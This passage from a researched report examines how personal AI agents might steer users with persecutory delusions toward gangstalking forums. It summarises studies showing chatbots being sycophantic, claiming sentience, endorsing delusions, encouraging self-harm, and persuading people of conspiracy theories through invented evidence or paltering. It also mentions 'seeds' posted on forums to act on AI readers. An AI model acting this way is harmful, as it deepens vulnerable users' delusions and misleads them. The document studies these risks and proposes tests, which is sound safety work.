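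Meta released its agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta (2026) says that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, send email and negotiate for the user, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can also make unprompted suggestions based on something a person mentioned only once. It can remember, for instance, which friends have dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party.

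Meta's announcement does not mention suggesting or joining groups, and none of OpenAI's five everyday examples for Dots involves finding one. These omissions are only weak evidence that the agents would not do so. An agent with a browser and an email address can usually fill in a forum's registration form, so it doesn't need a special feature for joining groups. Mark Zuckerberg has also written that personal agents will work to improve people's relationships and health. Suggesting a support group to a lonely user with a skin complaint would be an obvious way to try to improve both.

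Both companies have added safeguards. Muse asks before "sensitive actions", such as sending an email or making a purchase, and shows the user a record of everything it has done. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. It is unclear whether either company treats joining a forum as a sensitive action. A check designed to catch stolen passwords and unwanted payments might not flag a polite introduction to a forum of targeted individuals.

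Meta plans to offer a version of Muse later in 2026 that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta can't read them. This would benefit people with good reason to fear surveillance, but it would also make it harder for Meta to notice if Muse began sending many frightened people to the same forum.

### From a suggestion to an action

A person who receives a link to a forum can read it for weeks before deciding whether to post, and many never post. An agent can replace those weeks with one question, such as whether the user would like an introduction to the group. The user then decides based on the agent's description, possibly without having seen the forum. Someone who has approved dozens of sensible emails from the same agent may not look closely at the one that introduces them to the group.

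The agent could also check for replies and pass them on, so the user would hear from members without going back to the site. In the Reddit research, direct exchanges of this kind were the best predictor of joining, and an agent could set one up on the first day.

Proactive agents can also search without being asked. Suppose a user mentions in March that their phone has been clicking during calls, and by April has stopped thinking about it. An agent still looking for ways to help could then find a thread about phone surveillance and tell the user, who might reasonably take this as a sign that the clicking was worth worrying about. Neither company describes a case like this, but both describe agents that act on remembered details without a new request.

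Feedback could narrow these searches further. Pulse let people say which updates they found useful, and a user who marked updates about gangstalking as useful would presumably have received more of them. The wording of a question already slants search results, and the agent would choose that wording itself, based on a history the user can't easily see as a whole.

A long history could also help the user a great deal. Months of conversation might show what a single message about being followed would not, such as that the user had blamed the neighbours, then their colleagues, then a nurse, and had stopped sleeping. The history might instead show that the user dropped an earlier suspicion as soon as an electrician found the fault behind it. An agent with access to the calendar might notice that the user had cancelled every visit to their sister, and suggest calling her before suggesting any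 forum.

Whether memory helps depends largely on how the model uses it. A saved note that the user "is being followed by a group" could prompt concern about the user, or the agent could treat the note as fact and base its searches on it.

### Nineteen users and their chatbots

The most detailed evidence about long relationships with chatbots comes from people those relationships harmed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users, or about 20,600 per person. Some users volunteered through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others shared their logs through the Human Line Project. Journalists who had investigated some of the cases also referred participants, and their reporting corroborated the events described in the logs.

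The researchers drew up 28 labels for things users and chatbots did and had a Gemini model apply them to the messages. They also labelled a sample of 560 messages themselves. Their agreement with the model was 0.566, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.613 on a related scale.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts about a third of the time. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. One participant, who believed they were being watched and had to kill OpenAI employees, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

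Even in these severe cases, users showed delusional thinking in only 15.5% of their own messages, so a safeguard that checked one message at a time would have detected nothing unusual in most of them.

Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may be more likely to come up the longer people talk. The logs are not enough to determine which. The percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users, because every participant had reported harm and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

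Some of these users did by hand what a personal agent with memory could do automatically. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually told them, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Another participant tried to found a church, an ambition that would have been familiar to the Spiralists whose chatbots urged them to recruit.

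### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Nearly 90% of the chatbot messages in those logs came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested how other models would reply at the same points in the conversations, using 589 conversation histories from 18 of the participants. The histories averaged about 19 messages.

The test works one user message at a time. The model receives the original conversation up to that message and writes the next reply. A second model, GPT-5.1, checks whether the reply shows a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discard the reply and continue from the original transcript, including the original chatbot's replies. Every model therefore gets the same conversation, but a good early reply can't improve what comes later.

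The 16 behaviours fall into five categories, and three of the categories appear below. "Delusional" behaviour includes endorsing the user's delusion, and "relationship" behaviour includes expressing romantic feelings for the user. The Grok figure for delusional behaviour was calculated from the reported fall of 16.2 percentage points relative to the original transcripts.

| Source of the replies | Delusional | Relationship | Facilitating harm |
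|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |

The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% in the first column overstates how much models improved, because the researchers deliberately chose passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, and some of those passages caught it at its worst, so a rerun would tend to score lower even if the model hadn't changed. GPT-4o's score fell by 36 points when it was run again, even though it had written about 64% of the original replies in the selected passages. Comparing that rerun with GPT-5.4 is fairer, and still shows a reduction of more than two thirds.

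Selection probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's lower score. In the original conversations, the chatbot could often draw on far more than 20 messages, and the researchers found that extra context makes several of these behaviours more common. With 350 earlier messages added, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Adding 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship behaviour by about six. These two increases remained after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had behaved that way earlier in the conversation, so the models were not just copying previous replies.

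Even 350 messages is less than 2% of what the average participant in the chat-log study had exchanged. The 15.6% figure for GPT-5.4 could therefore be too low for someone who has talked to an agent every day for a year. It could also be too high, because an agent may keep short notes about its user instead of the full conversation, and notes may not affect a model in the same way as the full messages.

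Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4's mini version showed less delusional behaviour than the full model (11.2%), while the even smaller nano version showed more (18.0%). Among Anthropic's models, relationship behaviour was about twice as common in Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely showed delusional behaviour, but it also rarely discouraged users from harming themselves or others (5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4).

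The latest OpenAI model in this test is GPT-5.4, whereas Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. The improvement up to GPT-5.4 is encouraging, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so a later model is not necessarily safer.

### Thirty simulated days

Replayed excerpts show how a model replies at one point in a conversation, but not when it first detects that something is wrong. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied this by sending 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day. The simulated user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He first describes mildly strange experiences, then grows more suspicious of technology, and eventually includes the AI in his delusion.

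Four trained psychology students rated each reply by whether the model treated the conversation as ordinary, was unsure, or had begun to describe the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem. The table gives the results for eight of the models. "Settled" means the model kept to the mental health interpretation for at least three days in a row.

| Model | First raised a mental health problem | Settled on that view | Days on which it advised a break from chatbots |
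|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 9 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Three other models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never raised the possibility either. Over the month they offered more emotional support and less factual information, but they went along with the user's account throughout.

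Claude Haiku 4.5 responded earliest, but Sterna and colleagues describe its behaviour as premature medicalisation, since the user had reported only mild oddities by day 3. Someone who had a real stalker, or was just having a bad week, could find such a reply insulting and take the next question elsewhere. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem and comforted the user, but never suggested spending less time with the chatbot. The raters agreed poorly about how much emotional support the replies contained, so the finding about comfort is less certain.

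Each model went through the month only once, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the advice he got on day 5 could not change whether he slept, called a friend or got worse. The study covered four companies but not Meta, so it provides no direct evidence about Muse.

The results still suggest two problems for a personal agent. Before models recognised that the user might be ill, they most often responded by supplying information about what he asked. An agent with a browser would have far more information to supply, and could also look for groups during the same weeks. Advice to take a break is also harder to follow with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent that handles the user's email and bills keeps working after the user closes the chat window. The agent would have to stop some of its own searches for the break to have much effect.

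### When the agent reads the forum

A personal agent is likely to read much more of other people's writing than its user does. If it watches a forum for replies, it reads hundreds of posts by people who assume the stalking is real, and those posts may affect how it interprets the user's next message.

*DelusionEval* gives an indirect reason to expect this, because models behaved worse after reading more of a conversation shaped by delusions. The comparison is imperfect because those conversations included a chatbot's earlier replies. The model received these as its own, which may have made it more likely to give answers consistent with them. A forum thread would not have this effect. However, AI search platforms often repeated details from posts that researchers had planted about an invented concept, so a page can affect an answer without a long conversation.

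Some posts address AI models directly, such as the "seeds" that Spiralists published for people to paste into their chatbots. An agent that opens the page could read a seed without anyone pasting it, although a model trained to distrust instructions on web pages might ignore it. If the agent can also post, it could spread the seed. Researchers could test whether what an agent reads affects its later replies by giving one agent a week of forum posts and an identical agent material about gardening, then comparing their replies to an unrelated user who mentions a clicking phone.

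### How to test routing directly

*DelusionEval* and the simulated month score replies but don't record searches or introductions, so they can't show which communities an agent would connect a user to. An agent could correctly tell a frightened person that it can't confirm they are being stalked, then sign them up to a gangstalking forum because they had asked for company.

Researchers could measure where agents send users by giving them simulated users and a closed copy of part of the web. The copy would contain belief communities, peer groups that accept several explanations, a stalking charity, clinics, police pages and many irrelevant hobby groups. Registration forms and mailboxes would work, but all the members would be fictional, because letting test agents post on real forums would deceive people who already fear that strangers are deceiving them.

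Every simulated user would make the same request, to find people who would understand what they were going through, but each would have a different history. The first believes that an organised group is following them. The second has seen a former husband's friends outside her office three times. The third has found fibres in a sore, the fourth has been exhausted since an infection, and the fifth is lonely after moving to a new city. Because the request is the same, any difference in where the agents send these users must come from their histories or from chance.

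Each history would be written twice, once in plain words and once with a community's terms, where it has any. The agent would have the whole conversation, a few saved notes, or no memory at all. In half the runs, the user would make the request. In the rest, the user would ask for nothing, and the agent would have a standing instruction to be helpful for 30 simulated days. That makes 60 combinations (5 × 2 × 3 × 2).

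The researchers would log every step, because the same bad outcome can have different causes. The agent may have typed "gangstalking" when the user never had, which is a fault in the query, or it may have opened both the charity and the forum but named only the forum, which is a fault in the choice between them. The researchers should score the request for approval separately, based on whether the agent told the user what the group's members believe and what personal details it would share. They would also check whether the agent's introductory post presented the stalking as fact.

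People with clinical training, and ideally former members of such groups, would rate every group before the test, without knowing which ones the agents would choose. They would need to count two kinds of error: leading a user to a group likely to reinforce a delusion, and failing to mention a group that could help. An agent that refused to name any group would never make the first error, but it would be useless to the woman with the former husband and to the person in the new city.

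Each combination would need many runs. An agent that joined a harmful forum one time in 20 would have about a 36% chance of joining none in 20 runs, and about an 8% chance of joining none in 50. Fifty runs of all 60 combinations would be 3,000 runs per model, which would take a lot of computing but involve no patients. The researchers should also finalize the histories before they see how any model responds, so that their baseline does not have the same selection problem as the 86.2%.

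In half of the runs where an agent suggested a group, the simulated user could say no, and the researchers could see whether the agent dropped the idea, offered a different kind of group, or suggested the same one again the next morning. A simulated user can't show whether a real person would accept an introduction or be worse off for it.

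## Showing people opposing views: what experiments found

An assistant that finds a gangstalking forum for a user could add a link to a sceptical article, or could itself argue against the forum's explanation. Both seem like natural ways to counter selective exposure, people's tendency to seek information that agrees with their beliefs. Researchers have tested both, but mostly on political opinions and conspiracy theories.

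### A month of the other side on Twitter

A 2017 field experiment tested something close to the milder remedy of adding a link (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*). The researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposite side. To check that people were looking, the researchers also had the account post a picture of an animal twice a day. They deleted the pictures just before a weekly survey in which they asked participants to identify the animal.

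The researchers measured political views with ten policy questions, which they combined into a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer ended the month 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger estimate of 0.60 points for the Republicans who correctly answered every question about the account's posts, of whom there were only 53. The researchers calculated this by assuming that the account affected nobody else, which attributes the whole group's shift to those few, so it isn't separate evidence that closer reading produced a stronger backlash. They also could not identify the cause of the backlash. Reading more about politics of any kind might have had the same effect, and the account retweeted prominent figures, who tend to be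 more polarised than ordinary voters.

Later experiments have mostly found no backlash. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy reports offering Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets. News from the other side made people somewhat less hostile to the opposing party but did not detectably change their political opinions. In 2023 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported that they had cut like-minded content in some Facebook users' feeds by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. This had no measurable effect on polarisation or belief in false claims. Bail and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that two studies had failed to replicate earlier findings that correcting a factual error could strengthen people's belief in it.

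A sceptical link beside a forum would therefore probably neither harm nor help an ordinary believer much. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment on conversational search, a chatbot that opposed users' views also had only modest effects. But a conversation can respond to a person's reasons for believing, whereas a feed or a link presents everyone with the same material.

### Eight minutes with a chatbot

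Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated how true they thought it was from 0 to 100. The main analysis included only people who gave a rating above 50. Some of them then discussed the theory with the model, which had been given their reasons and told to persuade them out of it. The others talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

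In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among those who had not. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Both amount to a reduction of roughly 20%. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, the effect had not significantly weakened. About 14% did not answer, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, a substantial effect would have remained.

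These are large effects for such a short conversation, but most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the others. The conversation worked less well on people who considered the theory very important to their view of the world, and those who gave it the highest importance moved by about 6 points. People with little trust in institutions, or in AI, also tended to move less.

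In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they posted corrected files in their data archive, *Data from*. With these corrections, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average effect is still about 20% and present after two months. The point estimates above come from the original version, so their decimals may have changed. Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

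### Why specific evidence seems to matter

Two people can have different reasons for believing that the US government organised the attacks of 11 September 2001. One may think that burning jet fuel can't melt steel, and needs to hear that steel loses much of its strength well before it melts. The other may be thinking of a warning that officials ignored, and a paragraph about steel wouldn't address that. Someone writing a standard article has to guess which reason matters to the reader, and human sceptics often know less about the details than a committed believer does. Language models have an advantage because they can answer an obscure point at once.

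The follow-up experiments support this explanation. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, in *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed a person's own claims reduced their confidence in those claims more than a statement that the claims were wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values as well made no significant difference. The conversations were longer and more engaging than the statement, so the specific facts may not explain the whole difference between the two.

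In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI model still reduced these beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not seem to depend on a machine appearing neutral. For *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's use of reasons and evidence, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. People are not always good judges of what persuaded them, but their explanation fits the experiments.

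### The same method in reverse

Detailed falsehoods might make people believe a conspiracy theory if detailed evidence can talk them out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

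| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. With or without them, it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. Telling it to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by almost two thirds but left the effect of arguing against one about the same.

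The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not make the case for the conspiracy, and often argued against it while laying out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had fewer falsehoods to use and was less convincing. It was still somewhat persuasive because it could select suggestive facts and leave out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

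An assistant could easily mislead a user about gangstalking with true statements alone (paltering), because believers already cite genuine documents from Richmond's city council and the Pentagon. If it told a frightened user only about those documents, it would say nothing false. A rule about accuracy therefore has to cover the impression an answer leaves as well as each sentence in it.

The comparison between GPT-4o with and without the accuracy instruction is weaker than the others. The researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately instead of assigning them at random, and those who talked to the accurate version were about ten years younger on average. The results for GPT-5.2, a recent model, provide some further support. The researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to lie, but it usually argued against the theories without any reminder to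 be accurate, and belief fell by 14 points. Three other models of similar ability did not resist such instructions.

The experiments show what a model can do when instructed to promote a conspiracy theory. They don't measure how often models do so unprompted, and assistants are not normally instructed to do it. Still, a sycophantic model may start arguing the user's side without being told to, and users may not object. In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. It also raised their trust in AI more.

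The damage was reversible, at least within minutes. After a chatbot argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its claims. In the first experiment, this left belief about 6 points lower than at the start. Forum users get no such session afterward, and other members may have answers ready for the rebuttal.

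People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Chatbots that argued against a theory cut the share of participants who would probably post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while those that argued for it raised that share by under 9 points, even with the most effective models. So a chatbot might persuade someone privately without immediately leading them to recruit others, although the Spiralists who published their chatbots' manifestos show that such recruiting can happen.

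### False balance

A cautious developer might prefer an assistant that presents both sides without arguing for either. This works for a question such as whether a city should build a tram. But when the evidence for one side is far better, it produces false balance, presenting a well-supported claim and an unsupported one as equally supported.

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026), an audit at Queensland University of Technology, tested seven chatbot versions on nine conspiracy theories. The chatbots were ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini Flash 1.5, Perplexity, and Grok-2 Mini in its normal and "Fun" modes. Five of the theories were old ones about chemtrails, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the 11 September attacks, Barack Obama's birthplace and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. The other four concerned events of 2024,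 such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton.

The researchers played a "casually curious" user, someone who has heard a claim from a friend or in the news and wants to know more. They asked 5 to 15 questions about each theory, some neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and some leading ("Why are chemtrails so harmful?"). They recorded whether each answer contradicted the theory, recommended reliable sources, encouraged the user to look into the theory further, or engaged in "bothsidesing", their word for presenting conspiracy claims as equal to established facts.

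The chatbots showed the most false balance on the Kennedy assassination. FitzGerald writes in a separate summary that every chatbot set false claims beside true ones on this subject and would speculate about the Mafia or the CIA. In one answer, ChatGPT 4 Mini mentioned the CIA in its first sentence, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald. It later added that there was no concrete evidence of CIA involvement. Every statement in the answer could therefore have been accurate, but the order still gave the theory more prominence than it deserved.

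On most of the other subjects, the chatbots usually described the theory and then contradicted it. Perplexity did this most consistently. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, many of them about recent politics. The two versions of Grok were the most inclined to false balance, particularly Fun Mode, which joked about smoke and burnt toast when asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election. When a user who was only curious asked about 11 September, Fun Mode also sent them to websites and forums that dispute the official account. Direct observations of a chatbot directing someone to a belief community are rare.

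Leading questions did not make the answers worse. The chatbots contradicted the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. This is encouraging, because the wording of a search can strongly affect its results. But all these theories were famous or in the news, and a chatbot might have fewer facts to draw on when answering a leading question about V2K. The researchers also asked one question at a time, so they could not see whether the chatbots would stop contradicting a theory if the user persisted.

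Deciding what counts as false balance takes judgement. FitzGerald and colleagues describe the Kennedy theories as comprehensively debunked, but also acknowledge many open questions about the assassination. An answer could mention those questions without creating false balance, as long as it made clear how good the evidence is on each point.

The models are also old. The researchers collected the answers between October and December 2024, and the companies have since released several generations of newer models. xAI removed the Fun Mode button that December. A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, suggests that chatbots have improved (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries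 above search results did worse. The audit is therefore more useful for its categories than as a guide to current products.

False balance is easy to confuse with honest uncertainty. An assistant that says "Some people believe in voice-to-skull weapons and others don't" creates false balance, because it leaves out the lack of evidence for such weapons. If it says "I can't tell whether the man you saw on Tuesday was following you," it is being honest about what it doesn't know. An assistant should state firmly that evidence for the weapons is lacking, while admitting that it doesn't know whether the man was following the user.

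### Would any of this work on a delusion?

None of these experiments was designed to recruit people with psychosis. Some of the participants, who answered online surveys, presumably had a mental illness, but the results do not show how those people responded. The 2024 study recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory, and the 2026 study excluded anyone who was sure either way. A delusion, by definition, resists the kind of evidence the conversations provided.

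The evidence would also be harder to find. GPT-4 Turbo could answer claims about 11 September because investigators, engineers and journalists had written about the attacks for more than twenty years. Nobody has written about the cough on the bus or the car outside the flat. A model could invent an innocent explanation for each, but it would be a guess about something the user witnessed.

Part of a targeted individual's belief is public, though. A model can discuss in detail whether physics allows a device to transmit speech into someone's head from a passing car, even though whether somebody is doing this to the user is a private question. Conversations like those in the 2024 study might weaken the public part of the belief. A person who stopped believing in the device might then look for another explanation of the voices, or might decide that the persecutors used a different device. Nobody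 seems to have tested which is more likely.

The results on importance and trust are discouraging. Few beliefs can matter more to a person than the belief that a group is trying to destroy them. People on the gangstalking forums also often distrust anyone who doubts them, so they may think an assistant that argues with them is working with the group.

Allan Brooks's case is more hopeful. He stopped believing he had made a mathematical discovery when a second chatbot contradicted it. But he had asked that chatbot for another opinion, so his case is better evidence that contradiction helps people who have started to doubt than that it helps people who haven't.

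### What therapists do

In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist neither argues with the patient's belief nor agrees with it. The therapist starts with what happened and how it has affected the patient's life, rather than with whether the belief is true. They then examine the evidence together, including whatever supports the belief, and consider other explanations.

Suppose a patient believes that strangers will attack him if he goes out without his hood up. As long as he keeps it up, he can credit it with every uneventful walk. He and his therapist might therefore agree that he will walk to the corner shop with his hood down, after writing down what he expects to happen. If nobody attacks him, he has found evidence against his belief himself, rather than hearing from the therapist that the streets are safe. He may think he was lucky, so they try again at a busier time.

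Much of the therapy does not address the belief directly. Sleeping badly and spending hours a day worrying about persecutors usually make someone feel more threatened, so the therapist may begin with sleep or worry. A patient can accept this help without first admitting to being deluded, which probably makes it easier to begin.

Daniel Freeman and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested a recent version, the Feeling Safe programme, in a trial published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021. The 130 patients had persistent persecutory delusions and were at least 60% sure of them. Half received the programme, in which they worked on problems such as poor sleep, worry, low self-confidence and fear of going out. The others received befriending, in which a therapist met them regularly to talk about neutral subjects. This comparison helps separate the effect of the methods from that of having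 somebody kind to talk to.

At the end of the six-month treatment, conviction in the delusion was 10.7 points lower on a 100-point scale in the therapy group than in the befriending group, with a wide margin of error (about 2 to 20 points). In the 2024 experiment, conspiracy theorists' belief fell by more than 10.7 points in eight minutes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because befriending may itself have helped, but they give some idea of how much harder a delusion is to change.

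Older forms of the therapy have had smaller effects. A 2015 meta-analysis by Mehl, Werner and Lincoln found that they reduced delusions by 0.27 standard deviations compared with usual care. Compared with other psychological treatments, the advantage was 0.16 and could have been due to chance. In a 2014 review of trials of the therapy for schizophrenia, Jauhar and colleagues found almost no effect on symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations (0.08) when raters did not know which patients had received it. The therapy probably helps some people, especially in its newer and more focused forms, but it does not reliably remove delusions.

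These results also don't prove that arguing is harmful, since the comparison groups received ordinary care or other support, not arguments. The case against arguing rests more on clinical experience and on what members of belief communities say about people who contradict them. That seems a good enough reason for caution, because no method can help a patient who feels insulted and leaves.

An assistant can copy a therapist's manner more easily than the treatment. It can ask what happened, acknowledge the fear and suggest going to bed early, but it can't watch the patient's face, and it should not plan an outing for someone who may really have a stalker.

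### Which answer for which user

The experiments support giving curious users a direct answer. Someone who asks what V2K means should learn that targeted individuals use the term for a supposed weapon, that no good evidence shows anyone is using one on them, and that hearing voices has several known causes. Presenting the forum's claims as an equally credible second opinion would mislead this user. Refusing to answer would too, since they could ask a less careful assistant. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the 2026 experiments studied undecided people and found that their views could shift a lot in either direction.

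A committed believer in a public conspiracy theory needs an answer to their own reasons for believing it. Several experiments by overlapping groups of researchers, along with Nyhan's replications, suggest that this probably helps somewhat, at least for a couple of months. A link to a general debunking article is a poor substitute, and so is a list of prominent sceptics to follow, which is closer to what Bail and colleagues tested.

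When a user thinks that people are following them, the assistant should first ask what happened, how often, and whether the user knows any of the people. The follower might be a former husband, in which case the user needs practical help and possibly the police. If the user instead describes a growing list of strangers and a week without sleep, the assistant can say that it sees no good evidence of an organised campaign, offer help with the sleep, and suggest talking to a doctor or someone the user trusts. This advice is an inference from therapy with trained clinicians, so it deserves much less confidence than the advice about conspiracy theories.

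The assistant will often not know which of these users it is talking to. One reasonable approach is to calmly give specific evidence, once, about the public part of the belief. A user who says "I hadn't thought of that" is responding much as the participants in the 2024 study did, and the conversation can continue. If the user says the evidence is part of the cover-up, more argument will probably not help, and the assistant should turn to the fear and its effects. It should not start agreeing with the user to avoid conflict.

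The same caution applies to introducing users to other people. Sending a frightened user to a forum of sceptics would expose them to opposing views, and quite possibly to ridicule. A former believer might be a better person to disagree with them, although the evidence for that is mostly personal stories.

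## Rules for choosing sources and recommending groups

A developer has to decide how an assistant will behave before knowing whether a particular user needs evidence, sleep or the police. Suppose a user asks a personal agent to find a group for people stalked by organised strangers and sign the user up. The developer could reasonably have told the agent to fulfil the request, protect the user, inform the user, or respond as a clinician would.

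### One request, four answers

An agent that serves the request finds the largest active forum, opens an account and posts an introduction. Adults don't need permission to join clubs, churches and campaigns that their families think foolish. A company that decided which legal groups its hundreds of millions of users could meet would have a great deal of power, and it would sometimes be wrong, as officials were about long COVID. If the agent refuses, the user can still find the forum in minutes and may arrive with one more story about not being believed. The user may also have nobody else to talk to, and even a bad forum offers human company. In reported cases of chatbot-related psychosis, Au Yeung and colleagues describe people who withdrew from human contact while engaging intensely with the AI, though they say this pattern partly reflects their own clinical interpretation.

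A protective agent declines to find or join the forum, says so openly, and offers something else. Respecting a person's choice assumes that they can weigh the options, and a persecutory delusion interferes with the judgement this choice needs. Wrongly agreeing is also harder to undo than wrongly refusing, because the user can still join the forum later, but the agent can't take back the friends, vocabulary and daily reasons to be afraid that the user may soon find there. But no one has proven that forums make people worse, and refusing someone because of a plausible harm needs more justification than warning them about it.

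Under the informing approach, the agent finds the forum and explains that its members believe, without good evidence, that organised groups are stalking them. It also suggests a stalking charity and perhaps a former believer's account, then leaves the decision to the user. This arguably respects autonomy more than simply obeying the request, because someone who knows only a forum's name and size has little basis for a choice. The agent also doesn't have to work out who is asking. However, experiments suggest that a sceptical link has little effect on a committed believer, and an agent that gives the warning and then writes the user's introductory post has still connected them to the forum.

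A clinician would start with the distress and ask what happened, whether the user is safe tonight and when they last slept properly. People who ask for fellow sufferers may mainly want someone to take their fear seriously, and an assistant can do that without settling what caused it. But the assistant might never address the request, and a user who asked for a group and got three questions about sleep could reasonably feel dismissed. The approach also has a legal difficulty. In a letter to 13 AI companies, 42 Attorneys General (2025) from US states and territories wrote that providing mental health advice without a licence is illegal, and cited the laws of five states. Asking about sleep is surely allowed, but it is less clear how much further an assistant could go.

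### If someone really is following the user

Suppose that a user's ex-husband is stalking her and has talked his friends into watching her. The table compares what might happen to her and to a user with a persecutory delusion. These predictions are untested.

| Approach | User with a persecutory delusion | User whose former husband is stalking her |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | Meets people who confirm the belief every day | Shares personal details with strangers who may distrust the police |
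| Protect | Avoids an introduction but may find the forum alone | Remains in danger if the agent offers no alternative |
| Inform | Hears that the evidence is lacking, and may reject this | Gets the charity's details, with a caveat that doesn't apply to her |
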